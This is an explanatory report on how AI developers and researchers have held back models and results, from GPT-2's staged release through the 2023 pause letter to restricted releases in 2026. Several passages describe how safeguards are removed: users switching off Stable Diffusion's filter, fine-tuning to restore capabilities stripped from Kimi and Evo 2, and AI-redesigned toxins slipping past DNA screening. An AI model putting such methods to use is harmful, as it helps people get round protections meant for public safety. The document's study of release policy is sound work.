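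Text from the larger GPT-2 models was harder to detect. A simple classifier that counted words and word pairs distinguished the models' unrestricted output from human writing with 88 per cent accuracy for the smallest model and 74 per cent for the largest, where guessing would score 50. OpenAI built a better detector by further training an existing language model, and it reached about 95 per cent on the largest.

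When few posts are machine-written, a detector that is right 95 per cent of the time can flag more genuine posts than fakes. If a website receives a million posts, 1 per cent of them machine-written, and the detector is equally accurate on both kinds, it catches 9,500 of the 10,000 fakes and wrongly flags 49,500 genuine posts. OpenAI thought that a working system would need an accuracy of 99.9 per cent or more. It published its detector anyway, knowing that forgers could use it to test their own output.

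To test whether the model could be misused, a team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned it (trained it further on a small set of texts) to write propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists, Marxists and anarchists. It quickly reproduced each group's vocabulary. An existing detector missed most of the output but almost never flagged human writing, so even one or two flagged posts in a hundred from a single account would be grounds for suspicion.

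OpenAI monitored public forums with a history of disinformation and found people discussing misuse of GPT-2, but no working tools. The discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed most of it to press coverage of the original announcement, so OpenAI's own warning had probably prompted much of the interest. The people discussing misuse showed little technical skill. The monitoring could not rule out misuse by more capable groups, and the team knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. OpenAI's November statement that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse" therefore applied only to amateurs.

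### What other people did in those nine months

Some laboratories followed OpenAI's example. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built a similar model, GROVER, and at first released only the smaller versions. Hugging Face, a company that hosts and distributes AI models, chose not to release some of its own. The start-up AI21 published a text generator no larger than the GPT-2 and GROVER models that were already public. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had yet published a full-size model. This is the best evidence that the decision restrained anyone besides OpenAI, though each group may have had its own reasons for keeping a model private.

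Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, came close to publishing a model the same size as the largest version of GPT-2. Leahy's *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) describes how he trained it with about 200 hours of his own work and 600 to 800 euros, using computing power that Google lent him without a formal application. He promised to publish the model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

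An hour's talk with OpenAI staff did not persuade Leahy, but a conversation with a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did. He still thought GPT-2 was fairly harmless, but he came to believe that someone would eventually build something truly dangerous, and that researchers should by then be used to respecting one another's safety concerns.

Leahy gave up less by withholding his copy of GPT-2 than it first appeared. He admitted in his *Addendum* that the copy was much worse than the original. On one standard test of text prediction, where lower is better, it scored 109.47 against GPT-2's 8.63. He doubted that it was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download. But he thought others could use it as a shortcut to a stronger model, so there was still some point in withholding it.

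Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, released their own replica of GPT-2 in August. In *OpenGPT-2* (2019), they and their colleagues argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to copy, and that they had disproved this by copying it with no prior experience of language modelling. They put the cost at about $50,000 at commercial cloud prices, and Google again supplied the computing. Their model predicted text about as well as the original on most tests. They published the weights because others could also replicate the model, and because large models were then the best tool for detecting generated text.

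Gokaslan and Cohen also built on code from the GROVER team, which had published it while holding back its largest models. This saved them much of the work of replacing OpenAI's code. The students tried several times to reach the GPT-2 researchers about technical details but failed, while Solaiman and colleagues complained that they could seldom find out how far other replications had got.

Larger companies were also building such models. In August the chip maker NVIDIA trained a GPT-2-type model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of the one OpenAI was withholding. It published the training code but not the weights. In September the software company Salesforce released CTRL, a model slightly larger than the full GPT-2, along with its weights and an analysis of its possible effects on society.

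OpenAI acknowledged in November that others had released larger models since August, but said it had continued with its stages to give the community "a test case of a full staged release process". For the last part of the nine months, therefore, OpenAI was holding back a model whose equivalent was already public.

### Publicity stunt or rehearsal

Many critics had called the staged release a self-serving demonstration from the start. A company that describes its product as too dangerous to release is also advertising it. The criticism gained force because OpenAI let selected news outlets try a demo, as Fortune (2025) recalled, while most researchers could not examine the model at all.

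The other common complaint was that scientists outside OpenAI could not check its results or build on the full model. The groups able to make their own were mostly those with money or a contact at Google. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), published on the website of the teaching group fast.ai the day after the announcement, set out a case for release because that side had received little thoughtful attention, but it did not give a verdict on OpenAI. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company on the grounds that fakes had never been so easy to make and people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

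OpenAI replied that the field would one day need publication norms, shared expectations about which results, code or models to disclose and how, and that it was better to practise before a mistake could do serious damage. This is a reasonable argument for a rehearsal that sacrifices little, and delaying a research model by six to nine months was a fairly small sacrifice. The exercise also produced things that others could reuse, including the contract, the detector and the surveys. But if people remember it as a false alarm, they may be slower to believe the next warning.

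Clark became more cautious about such warnings. By 2024 he had moved to Anthropic, a rival company, and looked back at the decision in an essay that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) excerpted. Clark thought that people who understand a technology can often foresee its misuse, but have a poor record of predicting when it will happen and how severe it will be. He wrote that this becomes a serious problem when they use imagined future risks to justify present policy. He still supported the 2019 recommendation that governments monitor how AI develops and spreads.

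The argument resurfaced in 2025, when OpenAI cited GPT-2 as a case where caution was disproportionate to the model's apparent power. Fortune reported that Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and since left the company, accused it of rewriting history. He said the staged release was an early version of the gradual deployment that OpenAI now favoured, with lessons shared at each step. The record from 2019 mostly supports him. OpenAI had called the decision an uncertain experiment, and it released each larger model after looking at how people had used the smaller one.

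### Access without the weights

In June 2020 OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, through a paid interface instead of repeating the four-size release. Customers send text to the company's servers, where the model runs, and get back only the answer. Because customers never hold the weights, the company can filter requests, keep records, suspend an account or change the model after it finds a problem, which it can't do once people have downloaded a model.

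Toby Shevlane, a researcher on AI governance, called the general approach "structured access" in a 2022 paper. Developers let people use a system while controlling what they can do with it and preventing them from altering or copying it. This addresses much of the 2019 dispute, since outsiders can use the full model without being able to remove its safeguards. Researchers who need to look inside the model still can't, unless the developer makes special arrangements for them.

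It is harder to say whether structured access counts as restraint, because a company that sells access to a model has a commercial reason to keep the weights private even if it isn't worried about misuse.

Image generators tested the approach in 2022. In April, OpenAI opened DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, to a waiting list, with filters on violent and sexual content and rules against depicting real people. In August, Stability AI began offering a comparable model, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later. The weights leaked 12 days into the hosted stage, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), by Irene Solaiman, the lead author of the GPT-2 report. The leak made Stable Diffusion an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, and nobody could undo its release. Users could run it at home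 and switch off its safety filter.

OpenAI dropped the DALL-E 2 waiting list in late September. It credited better safety systems, but the timing strongly suggests that competition also played a part. Its filters still worked on its own service but no longer limited what someone with a decent graphics card could make.

In February 2023 Meta limited access to LLaMA, a family of language models, by sending the weights only to researchers who applied and agreed to non-commercial terms. About a week later somebody posted them on the forum 4chan. Solaiman and colleagues had warned in 2019 that each additional partner makes a leak more likely, and Meta had many. Giving researchers access through an interface risks some misuse of the service, but weights cannot be recalled once they leak. Even so, Meta loosened its terms in July 2023, when it released the successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to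 download and use commercially.

### Mythos and Kimi in 2026

The largest recent case of staging a release by who can use the model involves Anthropic, which Dario Amodei leads. On 7 April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model unusually good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) set out a programme to give the model to selected organisations, which would use it to secure critical software. Anthropic reported that the model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about and so have not fixed. An attacker could use the same ability to break in.

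Anthropic had no plans to make this version generally available. It first wanted to develop safeguards that would detect and block dangerous output, and it conceded in a project update that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had strong enough safeguards. Participants paid for access, so Anthropic still earned some revenue from the model, but it kept its most capable model from most of its customers.

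On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released a modified version to the public as Claude Fable 5, with guardrails against use in risky areas such as cybersecurity (BNN Bloomberg, *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability*, 2026). Its counterpart, Mythos 5, stayed restricted (Poireault, *New Anthropic Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All*, 2026). In August, Anthropic announced that Mythos 5 was available in its security product, along with a $35 million fund for securing open-source software (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). In October, it introduced three tiers of access that security professionals could apply for.

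Mythos was a stronger case for delay than GPT-2. The model had already found software flaws, so the danger was not speculative, and the people with early access had the specific task of fixing them. Once a software maker fixes a flaw and its users install the fix, attackers can no longer exploit it, even if they later obtain an equally good model. Willison, who was not among the trusted partners, found the security risks credible and called the extra time for defenders "a reasonable trade-off".

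The security expert Bruce Schneier argues in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* that limiting models to selected users is futile, because such limits rarely reach other countries or models that people run on their own machines. They can also hurt defenders. When attackers hit Hugging Face in 2026, the company could not use frontier models from OpenAI or Anthropic to analyse the attack, since both firms restricted their models' cybersecurity abilities and Hugging Face had no special access.

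The Hugging Face example raises a serious concern about who gets early access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) had proposed that a neutral "staged release board" make that choice, partly so that auditors would not fear losing access if they published unflattering results. Anthropic decided for itself whom to admit. But "futile" is too strong, because the repairs defenders make during a delay remain useful after it ends.

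Moonshot, a Chinese company, faced a different problem in October 2026 because it planned to publish the weights of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Filters on a hosted service would not cover copies that people run themselves. So Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The previous model had scored 33 per cent.

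Moonshot therefore gave up 9.5 points of a possible 57.5-point gain, or about a sixth. It went beyond stating its values by accepting a weaker product on a measure that some customers care about. The model it released was still far better at hacking than the one before. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, praised the company's frank account of how it had measured and reduced the model's ability to write working exploits, but noted that outsiders could not check the figures until they had the weights. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November.

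### What a few months are worth

A developer that withholds a model keeps its abilities from the public only until someone else releases an equivalent. OpenAI held GPT-2 back for nine months, but someone else released an equivalent after about six. Anthropic's lead over the open-weight developers is also a matter of months. Kimi K3.1 Pro became downloadable seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos. One test score does not establish that it can find flaws as well as Mythos can, but Anthropic has to plan for an open-weight model that does.

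Whether a model stays private depends more on how many groups can build it than on how careful the typical group is. Suppose each capable group has a 90 per cent chance of keeping the model private and decides independently. With five groups, the chance that all of them hold back is 59 per cent. With twenty, it is 12 per cent. Real laboratories influence one another, as Leahy's change of mind showed, so the true odds may be better. They still worsen as the model gets cheaper to build, which happens quickly. Gokaslan and Cohen needed about $50,000 of computing in 2019. Five years later, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reproduced GPT-2 in a day for $672, according to *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*.

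This favours short delays with a specific use over long ones meant to give society time to adapt. Software makers can fix many flaws in nine weeks. It is much less clear how the public used its nine months to prepare for machine-written text, apart from reading that it was coming. Withholding a finished model also doesn't slow work on its successor, so the delays to training that companies discussed in 2026 were a different kind of proposal.

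Developers also can't correct mistakes in a model once they have released its weights. If people find a way round Fable 5's guardrails, Anthropic can change the guardrails for every user at once. Someone could fine-tune Kimi K3.1 Pro on the cyberattack material that Moonshot left out, much as the Middlebury team trained GPT-2 to write propaganda. Moonshot could then improve its next model, but it couldn't recall the copies people already have.

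## Could AI researchers agree on what not to publish?

AI researchers never agreed on which results to withhold, although from 2018 they tried a secrecy policy at one institute, conference rules, plans for a review board and a public rebuke. Holding back a finished model, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, deals with only part of the problem, because a paper that explains a method can also help someone do harm. The same paper may help someone else prevent that harm.

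### Attackers and defenders

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether publishing a piece of research helps attackers or defenders more. Attackers gain most when they can use the knowledge but could not have discovered it or got it from one another, a range of ability Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". A skilled programmer may need only the paper, while someone who can only run other people's software needs the code or the trained model.

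Defenders also gain most from new information they can use. How much they gain depends too on how many people will start working on a protection, whether a good one is possible, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it. These factors differ sharply between a software flaw and a method for faking a person's voice or face.

| Factor | Flaw in a widely used program | Method for faking a voice or a video |
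|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Often, because flaws are easier to find than scientific discoveries | Some governments might, but most criminals would not |
| Can attackers use it? | Easily, if they also get working attack code | Easily with a trained model, less so with only a paper |
| Do defenders learn something new? | Usually, because a program can hide many flaws | Often not, because the misuse is obvious and large platforms employ their own AI researchers |
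| Is there a good fix? | Yes, a patch that removes the flaw, often within weeks | No complete one |
| Can the fix reach everyone? | Yes, often through automatic updates | Only slowly, because people would have to change how they recognise one another |

A researcher who finds a software flaw normally tells the software's maker first, waits for a patch and then publishes. By then, only people who have not updated are still vulnerable.

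Shevlane and Dafoe's main AI example is a fraud in which criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone. They exploited people's trust in familiar voices, which nobody can patch. Faked video exploits the same trust in faces. Detection software helps somewhat, but using it on telephone calls could mean monitoring everybody's conversations and flagging some genuine ones. Forgers can also use the detector to filter their own output. The GROVER team found that the articles left after such filtering were harder to detect, unless the detector had trained on many of them.

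Both sides in the argument over GPT-2 borrowed ideas from computer security. OpenAI called its policy an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from that field. Aaron Gokaslan, who helped to replicate the model, objected that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before disclosing them. Shevlane and Dafoe thought the comparison misleading because society cannot install a patch against convincing text. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security more than help it in a significant fraction of cases, and would do so more often than publishing software flaws does.

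Their calculation left out the other benefits of openness, such as scientific progress and outsiders' ability to see what laboratories are working on. A paper that fails their test might therefore still be worth publishing.

Researchers often argue that withholding a result is pointless because another group will soon publish it. Shevlane and Dafoe told them to ignore this and ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This advice is sensible for a field that can decide jointly, but a researcher who follows it alone may lose the credit for a discovery and, like OpenAI with GPT-2, gain only a short delay.

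### Secrecy at one institute

In November 2018, three months before OpenAI announced GPT-2, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) decided on its own to make its research "nondisclosed-by-default" (MIRI, 2018). Most results would stay inside the institute unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

MIRI was trying to work out the basic concepts people would need to direct a very capable AI system, and it worried that the same concepts might help others build one. It illustrated the problem with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic tracks rounding errors and does nothing to make computers faster, so its inventors could safely publish it. Probability theory, however, was central to the discovery of modern machine learning. MIRI could not tell in advance which of these its own results would resemble.

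The institute also thought secrecy would improve the research. Staff had been avoiding ideas whose consequences they had not yet thought through, and reported thinking more freely in closed sessions.

As a non-profit with no model to sell, MIRI had little commercial reason for secrecy. It could also enforce its policy of withholding research, since the policy applied only to its own staff. But outsiders could not judge whether the withheld work was dangerous or any good. MIRI admitted that the policy might disappoint people who wanted to work on AI safety. By 2024 it had moved towards public policy and outreach, which it had deliberately set aside in 2018.

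### What conferences asked of authors

Conferences have power over many more researchers, because careers in AI depend heavily on getting papers accepted. They can enforce rules on their own submissions. For example, STOC 2027, a theoretical computer science conference, limits each author to five papers and, according to its programme committee, requires a video explanation of each paper. But conferences can't stop anyone from posting a rejected paper online.

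In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, required every paper to discuss the work's possible good and bad effects on society. Reviewers could also flag ethical concerns. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) reports that the organisers sent 13 flagged papers with strong technical reviews to ethics advisers. The organisers rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact section or removed problematic data. NeurIPS had received over 9,400 submissions, so about one in 700 went to the advisers.

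Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the impact statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. They counted any statement longer than 60 words as a real attempt and read the 361 shorter ones to identify opt-outs. About 10 per cent of papers had opted out, typically by saying that the requirement was not applicable. The share was 25 per cent among theory papers and 1 per cent among papers on the social aspects of machine learning. The average statement was 169 words long, and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, was 4,337 words.

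Ashurst and colleagues counted words meaning "positive" and "negative" to compare how much authors wrote about benefits and harms. The positive words appeared 4.6 times per statement on average, and the negative words 3.6 times. They called this a crude measure because an author can describe a benefit, such as a medical use, without using any of these words. They also cite a closer reading of 300 statements, in which 24 per cent discussed bias and 19 per cent privacy. In a survey they cite, just under half the authors had spent less than an hour on their statement.

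Some authors thought carefully about their statements, and a few brought in outside help. But the organisers set no standard of quality and gave authors little reason to do more than the minimum. The statements also can't show whether the rule led anyone to withhold a result, because they all come from papers that the conference published.

NeurIPS dropped the separate statement after one year. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, explained that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. One question on the new checklist was whether authors had discussed possible negative effects. They could answer "no" without risking rejection, since the organisers wanted to reward candour. Authors now had to fit any discussion of harms within the page limit alongside technical material, though the organisers raised the limit from eight pages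 to nine.

Ethics review continued under the checklist. The reviewers could only advise, but the programme chairs could reject a paper on ethical grounds. NeurIPS reported that they did so once in 2021.

ICLR, another large AI conference, provides better evidence about what authors do after a warning, because it publishes rejected submissions along with their reviews. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) found 2,498 submissions with ethics flags, of which 1,857 had been unsuccessful or withdrawn. They traced 446 of these to later public versions and compared the two versions of each paper by hand.

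| What the authors changed in response to the concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing observable | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34% |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped the concessions after a rejection. One author told Nishi and colleagues that reviews were "mostly to filter out papers". Only three of the 25 authors they invited agreed to an interview, but the comparison of papers does not depend on the interviews.

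The 17 per cent could overstate the flags' influence, since some authors may have changed their methods for other reasons, or understate it, since researchers who abandoned a project after a flag left no later version to find. Many flags concerned privacy or fairness, so the figure is only a rough guide to how authors would treat a warning about a dangerous capability. Nishi and colleagues want authors to tell the next conference confidentially about earlier flags, so that the concern is not lost when a paper is rejected.

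### Proposals for a common body

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, spent two years discussing publication with people in the field. Some thought the consequences of research were not their concern, some felt responsible but did not know what to do, and others agreed on the aim but disagreed strongly about the method.

Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) offers six recommendations as a basis for discussion. Under these, individual researchers would disclose more in their papers, including the computing power they used, and make it normal to talk about the consequences of research. Research leaders would review consequences earlier and commend staff who identify bad ones. Conferences and journals would add consequences to their reviewing criteria and set up a separate process for risky papers.

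For work on manipulating video, the Partnership suggested that authors describe legitimate uses, such as special effects in films, and point to ways of detecting fakes. This would give readers more information to judge the work, but the author would still publish the method. The Partnership left creating advisory bodies and sorting research by risk for later work.

A year later, researchers at Stanford University designed an advisory body of this kind. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, observed that each developer followed its own policy. Meta favoured fairly open release, OpenAI offered access through an interface, and Google and DeepMind had published only papers about their largest models. The Stanford group hoped that norms would develop from a series of individual decisions, much as common law develops from cases, and did not expect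 everyone to agree on one policy.

Under its plan, a developer would announce that a model was available for research. A scientist would then submit a two- or three-page proposal stating what access the work needed and how to manage the risks. At least three members of a review board, including the developer, would assess it and recommend approval, rejection or delay. The developer would still make the final decision, but everyone could see when it had gone against the board's recommendation.

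This would have put some pressure on companies without asking them to give up control, which made it easier for them to accept, but a company willing to ignore criticism could do as it liked. The plan covered only access for researchers, not commercial products. In February 2023, nine months after the proposal, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* noted that discussions of safe release still had no standards body or default convener. The Partnership on AI later turned to guidance for companies that provide models, and asked for public comments by January 2024.

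### The GPT-4chan letter

AI researchers agreed most widely about GPT-4chan, a case few of them wanted to defend. Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a large YouTube channel, made the model by fine-tuning an open-weight language model on posts from a 4chan message board known for racist and antisemitic abuse. In June 2022 he revealed that bots using it had written over 30,000 posts on the board in a few days. He also put the weights on Hugging Face for anyone to download.

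Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face before the release, but the company's feature for restricting access was not ready. Hugging Face later restricted access and then removed the model. By then people had downloaded it more than 1,400 times, and several had posted copies elsewhere, according to The Gradient (2022). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called the posting experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate", Fortune (2022) reported.

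Kilcher called the project a prank and challenged critics to name a concrete harm, or even a likely one that existing models could not also cause. A commentary in *The Gradient* replied that GPT-4chan saved an imitator the work of training a model to produce abuse. By Shevlane and Dafoe's analysis, the model would be most useful to people who could run a model but not train one.

On 21 June Percy Liang and his Stanford colleague Rob Reich circulated a statement condemning Kilcher's conduct. Liang had helped write both the NeurIPS checklist and the Stanford proposal. By 5 July the statement had 360 signatures, including those of Yoshua Bengio and staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

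The signatories could agree because the statement was narrow. They accepted that someone might reasonably train a model on hateful text, for example to detect such text, and objected to deploying the bots deceptively. They did not say which models a careful researcher should keep private. They acknowledged that the field still lacked norms for responsible development and deployment. Their statement came after Hugging Face had acted, and it carried no penalty beyond embarrassment.

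### Secrecy for business reasons

Companies did start to publish less, but mostly to protect themselves from competitors. In March 2023 OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* gave no details of the model's size, training data, hardware or training method. The company cited both competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected safety to matter more later.

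Google DeepMind also tightened its publication rules. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. Staff said the company was reluctant to release work that might help competitors or reflect badly on Google's Gemini models. The newspaper also reported that DeepMind had blocked a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT, although a person close to the matter said the company routinely published such work after giving the affected firm time to fix the problem.

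Commercial secrecy can slow the spread of a dangerous method, but it is a poor substitute for a safety norm because a company withholds what would help its rivals. It may keep secret a cheaper way to train a model that poses little danger, or an embarrassing safety result that other laboratories need. The company also keeps using any dangerous method it withholds. Under a safety norm, researchers would withhold dangerous details from everyone who might misuse them and share protective findings, even with competitors.

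### Protein designers and the DNA order

The closest successor to the biologists' agreement of 1975 came from scientists who use AI to design proteins. In March 2024 more than 90 of them signed *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI for Protein Design*, and the number later passed 170. They promised to avoid research likely to cause overall harm, assess the risks of their AI systems, report worrying practices, and buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders for dangerous sequences.

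The promise about DNA is unusually easy to check because it concerns a purchase. It also covers a step where a supplier can intervene by refusing an order. A protein design is only a computer file until a laboratory makes the molecule, which usually involves ordering DNA. However, the signatories did not agree to withhold any model or type of result. The promise probably required little change from most of them, because many large suppliers already screened orders.

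Screening has had serious gaps. In a 2024 test, Kevin Esvelt's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. AI makes screening harder because it can redesign a toxin so that its sequence no longer resembles the original. Wittmann and colleagues used AI to produce tens of thousands of variants of 72 dangerous proteins and found that screening software missed many of them (*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, 2025). After its makers updated the software, it caught about 97 per cent of the variants that seemed most likely to work, based on computer predictions. The team did not make the proteins.

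Wittmann's group followed the practice for software flaws by telling the people who could fix the problem before publishing. It also kept the most sensitive data and code out of the paper and arranged for an independent biosecurity organisation to vet anyone who asked for them. Co-author Eric Horvitz of Microsoft had co-chaired the AI panel at Asilomar in 2009. This approach worked because a small number of suppliers and software makers could install the fix, but no similar group can protect the public from faked video.

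Suppliers still need a reason to turn away business. In 2024 the White House set out a framework that would require federally funded scientists to buy from companies that screen, much as NIH had attached its rules to grants. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days.

Some developers have tried to remove the danger from the model itself. In February 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA from across the living world. Its developers excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from the training data, and reported that the model performed poorly on those viruses as a result. They gave up a capability that some virologists would have found useful, and the protein designers had not promised to do that.

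A skilled group with access to the weights can restore some of the capability that the exclusion removed. Black and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned a smaller version of Evo 2 on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans. The model became better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen, and it could identify coronavirus variants that evade immunity slightly better than chance (0.6 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5). These abilities are still far from designing a working human virus.

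Within days of Evo 2's release, about 300 people met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the original conference. Their agenda was broader than the biologists' had been in 1975, and included both AI and biological weapons. They produced separate appeals, which they called "entreaties", rather than voting on a single set of rules as their predecessors had.

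## Did the 2023 call for a six-month pause stop anything?

No AI laboratory has reported stopping or postponing a training run because of the open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2017 Asilomar conference. The institute called for a moratorium on training itself, whereas staged release and publication norms apply only once a model or paper exists. The letter was therefore the closest that anyone in AI had come to the biologists' letter of 1974.

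### What the institute asked for

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to immediately pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days before the date on the letter. The letter called for the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all the key developers, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange this quickly.

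During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue, including work on making existing models safer. The signatories also wanted developers to help policymakers set up regulators, establish liability for harm and track large concentrations of computing power. They did not explain how anyone would verify the pause. Tracking computing power might have made this possible, but the means of doing so had yet to be built.

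The institute tried to hold developers to what they had already endorsed. It quoted the 2017 principle on planning for advanced AI with due care, and a recent OpenAI statement that it might at some point be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit how fast they increased the computing power used to create them. The institute replied, "We agree. That point is now."

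The open letter's precedents came from biology. A footnote listed human cloning, changes to the human germline (the DNA that people pass on to their children), gain-of-function research (which can make a virus more dangerous) and eugenics as things society had paused. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added the 1975 Asilomar conference. The footnote's examples are weak precedents for the voluntary halt that was the letter's main request, and they better support its fallback, a government moratorium. Many countries prohibit human reproductive cloning by law, and the American government paused some gain-of-function research in 2014 by withholding funding.

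### Who signed, and what they expected

The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting AI experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the heads of several non-profits. According to Fortune (2023), the first 1,100 or so signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. Leahy was the student who had held back his copy of GPT-2 in 2019.

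By 2026, the institute had counted 31,810 signatures. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, put the total above 50,000 within two months of the letter's publication, perhaps because they included names that the institute had not yet checked. Someone had shared the letter on social media before the institute was ready, and people had added others' names to it without permission.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic did not sign the 2023 letter, though Hassabis had signed the less demanding 2017 principles. In 1974, Cohen and Boyer signed a letter that restricted work in their own field. Most of the 2023 signatories, by contrast, were asking others to stop, because few of them could train anything stronger than GPT-4.

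The signatories had little hope of success, judging by those who spoke to Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, then students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Struckman and Kupiec emailed the first 100 signatories with public addresses and nearly all the early ones connected with MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people.

Almost none of these people had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, did not believe any signatory expected one. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. They signed because they thought AI was moving too fast. Some hoped to give cautious companies an excuse to slow down, others to push regulators into acting or to alert the public. Benjamin Rosman, a computer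 scientist in South Africa, worried about the usual habit of releasing software and fixing it later, because with AI people might get only one chance to get something right. A few wanted more than the letter asked for. James Koppel thought no system more powerful than GPT-4 was safe to develop.

About three-quarters of the people Struckman and Kupiec contacted did not take part, and those who did may not be typical. Most of the conversations took place in late April and early May, by which time no company had agreed to pause, so some signatories may have remembered being less hopeful than they were. But Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, also told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop the companies, and a request puts little pressure on its recipients when its own supporters expect it to fail.

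### The six months, laboratory by laboratory

OpenAI came closest to doing what the signatories wanted, though it never agreed to a pause. At an MIT event in April, Altman complained that the letter was missing "most technical nuance about where we need the pause", SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. He also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. On 16 May he told a Senate subcommittee that the company had no plans to start within the next six months.

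Altman's testimony in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037* suggests that the letter did not cause this delay, which would otherwise count as real restraint. He said that OpenAI saw no reason not to train a new model, and that he wanted audits and safety standards instead of a "calendar-clock pause". He expected OpenAI to one day find something it did not understand and need to stop, but this had not happened yet.

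OpenAI had other reasons to wait. It had just released GPT-4, after holding the finished model back for more than six months. In April Altman said that the era of giant models was ending and that OpenAI would improve its models in other ways, according to BigDATAwire's *Sam Altman Debunks GPT-5 Rumors, Shifts Focus to Improving Existing Models* (2023). A gap before the next big training run was therefore likely with or without the letter. By November 2023 Altman was telling the Financial Times that OpenAI was working on GPT-5, which it launched in August 2025 (Fortune, 2025). The long wait for a model called GPT-5 does not show restraint, because OpenAI released several models stronger than the original GPT-4 in the meantime.

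None of the other main developers announced a pause.

| Company | What it did after the letter | Was the model more powerful than GPT-4? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Built products on GPT-4 and said it was not training GPT-5 | It announced no such model in the six months |
| Google | Released PaLM 2 in May 2023 and said that Gemini was in training | PaLM 2 was generally weaker; Gemini's largest version was stronger on most of Google's tests |
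| Anthropic | Released Claude 2 in July | Generally weaker |
| Meta | Released Llama 2 in July for almost anyone to download | Weaker |
| xAI | Musk announced the company in July and its first model, Grok, in November | Weaker |

The signatories had objected to training models stronger than GPT-4, so companies could release PaLM 2, Claude 2 and Llama 2 without going against the request. Gemini is the clearest case of a laboratory going against it. Google announced in May that it was training the model, and in December it published test results that put the largest version ahead of GPT-4.

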